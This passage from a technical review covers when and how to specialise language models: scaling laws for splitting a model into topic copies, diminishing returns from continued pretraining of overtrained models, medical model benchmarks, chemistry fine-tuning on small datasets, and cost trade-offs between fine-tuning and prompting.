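Hernandez and colleagues took the pretrained model as given, but a developer who runs both stages has to decide when to stop general training and begin specialising. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for a developer who wants to cover several fields. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 topics and trained one model on all of it for D tokens. They then trained 16 copies of this model, each on its own topic for a further D′ tokens, for a total budget of D + 16 × D′ tokens. A small program sends each question to the copy with the closest topic.

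A general token improves all 16 copies, whereas a specialised token improves only one. Splitting therefore begins to pay once a specialised token lowers the loss on its own topic by more than 16 times what a general token would. To find the best moment, Seto and colleagues extended Hoffmann's formula to two stages:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D′^α₁ + c × D^α₂) + B / N^κ

L is the loss on one topic. General text counts towards the same term as specialised text, but at a rate set by c and its own exponent. E_Δ is an extra loss that general text cannot remove, and it shrinks as the model or the amount of specialised text grows. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Seto and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A formula fitted to the models with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted the largest models' losses with an average error of 0.012.

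For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the formula allocated 340 billion to general training, leaving about 24 billion for each copy. Larger models needed more general training before splitting was worthwhile. With a bigger budget, the best amount of general text rose, but its share of the budget fell. Skipping the general stage gave much worse results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

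The gains were modest. Across eight question sets, including MMLU and ARC, split models scored 1.5 to 2% higher than unsplit models of the same size trained with the same compute. The 2.7-billion-parameter copies also beat a single 6.7-billion-parameter model by 0.6%. On five specialised collections, including legal opinions and medical papers, perplexity improved by 9.3% on average. However, the developer has to store all 16 copies. The topics also all came from the same web text, which may be closer to the general material than a hospital's notes are.

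### Why do heavily trained models gain less?

Most organisations start from a model that someone else has pretrained, often for far longer than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Pak and Barati Farimani note that the Qwen3 models had about 36 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which for the version with 8 billion parameters would be 4,500 tokens per parameter. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, asked whether such models still learn well from new material. In more than 450 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, they varied the number of general tokens, D₁, and the number of second-stage tokens, D₂. For continued pretraining, the second-stage text was program code or mathematics. The loss on that text followed

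L = A × D₁^−α₁ × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

More general training lowers the model's loss at the start of the second stage, through the first power of D₁. But it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so the loss then falls more slowly as field text is added. For example, if the exponent goes from −0.20 to −0.15, ten times as much field text removes 29% of the reducible loss instead of 37%.

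A simpler law lacks this interaction. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a form in which field text works at the same rate however long the base model has trained:

L = (A × D₁^−α₁ + F) × D₂^−α₂ + E

F, which the study calls the *transfer gap*, stands for what even unlimited general text cannot supply. Liew and Kato's formula had a typical error of 0.0016 on code and 0.0017 on mathematics, compared with 0.0022 and 0.0033 for the study's formula. Both formulas' errors are tiny, so the slowdown in continued pretraining is measurable but mild. The slowdown was stronger when Liew and Kato enlarged a trained network and kept training it.

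The result doesn't justify choosing a lightly trained base model. A heavily trained one starts ahead and, according to the formula, falls behind only after a very long second stage. Liew and Kato looked for that reversal in enlarged models, but random variation between runs hid any difference at such lengths. They also found larger gradients in heavily trained models, which suggests that these models are harder to adjust but doesn't establish the cause.

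### Does the specialised version beat its own base model?

Scaling laws describe loss, and a hospital needs good answers. Four studies compared medical models with general ones from the same family:

- Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, continued the pretraining of three models on 5.1 billion words of German medical web text, then merged each with its original.
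- Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The models had to choose the right definition of a term from a patient record, and to decide whether a term was jargon.
- Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, used 534 questions from French medical exams about the methods and weaknesses of 37 research papers. An answer counted only if it contained every correct option and no others.
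- Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, asked 12 questions about each of 20 photographs of wounds.

The scores are percentages:

| Test | General model | Score | Specialised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| German medical questions | Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| | Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Defining jargon | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 74.1 |
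| Spotting jargon | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| Appraising papers | Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 19 | 13 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 28 |
| Wound images | Gemma 3 | 33.8 | 25.8 (4B), 17.5 (27B) |

Specialisation clearly helped only in German. The two smaller models gained more than 6 points each, while the largest gained 3, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. The largest model was stronger and had less to learn, but its size and its earlier training could both have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated in these data. Specialisation may have helped in German partly because German medical text is a small part of most pretraining data. BioMistral, a version of Mistral adapted to mostly English medical papers, scored only 43.6 on the same tests, or 48.2 after merging.

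Doll and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of free-text answers. Adapted Qwen beat its original version 66% of the time, and its win rate against the general 24-billion-parameter model rose from 9% to 31%, so specialisation narrowed the gap without closing it. The adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original version despite scoring higher on tests. Merging had not fully repaired the smaller models either, as the adapted Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation.

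In the jargon study, medical training seems to have shifted the model's judgement more than its knowledge. The two-point difference on definitions is within the margin of error, but UltraMedical tended to call any term in a medical record jargon. In 367 of the 368 cases that it got wrong and Llama got right, it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. It was also overconfident. When Keng and Sun reduced the weight of a few internal components that favoured the answer "jargon", the gap with the general model closed.

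On the appraisal of papers, only the Qwen3-8B result was statistically significant, and the medical version did worse. The wound study is the weakest of the four. Xue and colleagues did not state the size of their Gemma 3 model, so it may not match either MedGemma model in size. They also marked hedged answers as wrong. At least five of the 12 questions were yes-or-no, and guessing at random on those alone would give an average score of 21% on the whole test, more than the larger MedGemma scored. Much of its low score must therefore have come from not giving plain answers. HuluMed, another medical model, scored 40%, and ChatGPT scored 72.5%.

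### Small datasets in chemistry

Fine-tuning has a better record in chemistry, where each data point may require a laboratory experiment. Jablonka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on small datasets about polymers, porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, and molecules that change shape in light. They turned the data into questions and answers, with molecules written as text (ethanol is "CCO" in the common SMILES notation). According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), the fine-tuned models matched or beat dedicated machine-learning models on various tasks. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) and *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) both report that the advantage appears mainly when data are scarce, as Hernandez's law would suggest.

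Fine-tuning can fail when there is too little data, though. In a follow-up that *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes, every model fine-tuned on only 15 data points did worse than a random baseline. Results also depend on the property being predicted. *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (2023) reports that when fine-tuned language models predicted the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, their errors were about ten times those of standard methods. The errors came close to the standard ones only when the models predicted the difference between a quick calculation and a more accurate one, in which case the quick calculation already accounted for most of the physics.

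### Choosing a method

With a dozen or so labelled examples, prompting is safer than fine-tuning, which can do worse than guessing when it has so few examples. With several hundred reliable labels in a fixed scheme, fine-tuning is usually worthwhile, as it was for maintenance codes and health claims. It is less promising when a small model has to learn to write whole answers from a few hundred examples, as the Indonesian nutrition study found.

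Computing costs rarely decide the choice between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a large one. At Kumar's prices, a small fine-tuned model recovers its training cost after about 640 predictions that would otherwise go to GPT-5. Labelling can cost far more than computing, because an expert who needs a minute for each of Kumar's 1,008 training examples would spend about 17 hours on them.

Continued pretraining needs no labels, but it needs far more text and usually a further step to restore instruction following. Pak and Barati Farimani found it better to start from an instruction-tuned model, because the untuned Gemma 3, once adapted, did worse than even the unadapted tuned version. The method makes most sense when the field's text is plentiful but rare in general pretraining data, and when privacy or cost rules out a large model, as for the German hospitals that Doll and colleagues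 had in mind. For English-language medicine, the matched comparisons give little reason to expect a gain.

The original model may also have abilities that go unused. When Bonzi and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, its score on the appraisal questions rose from 19% to 35%, a larger gain than medical training produced in any of the four studies.
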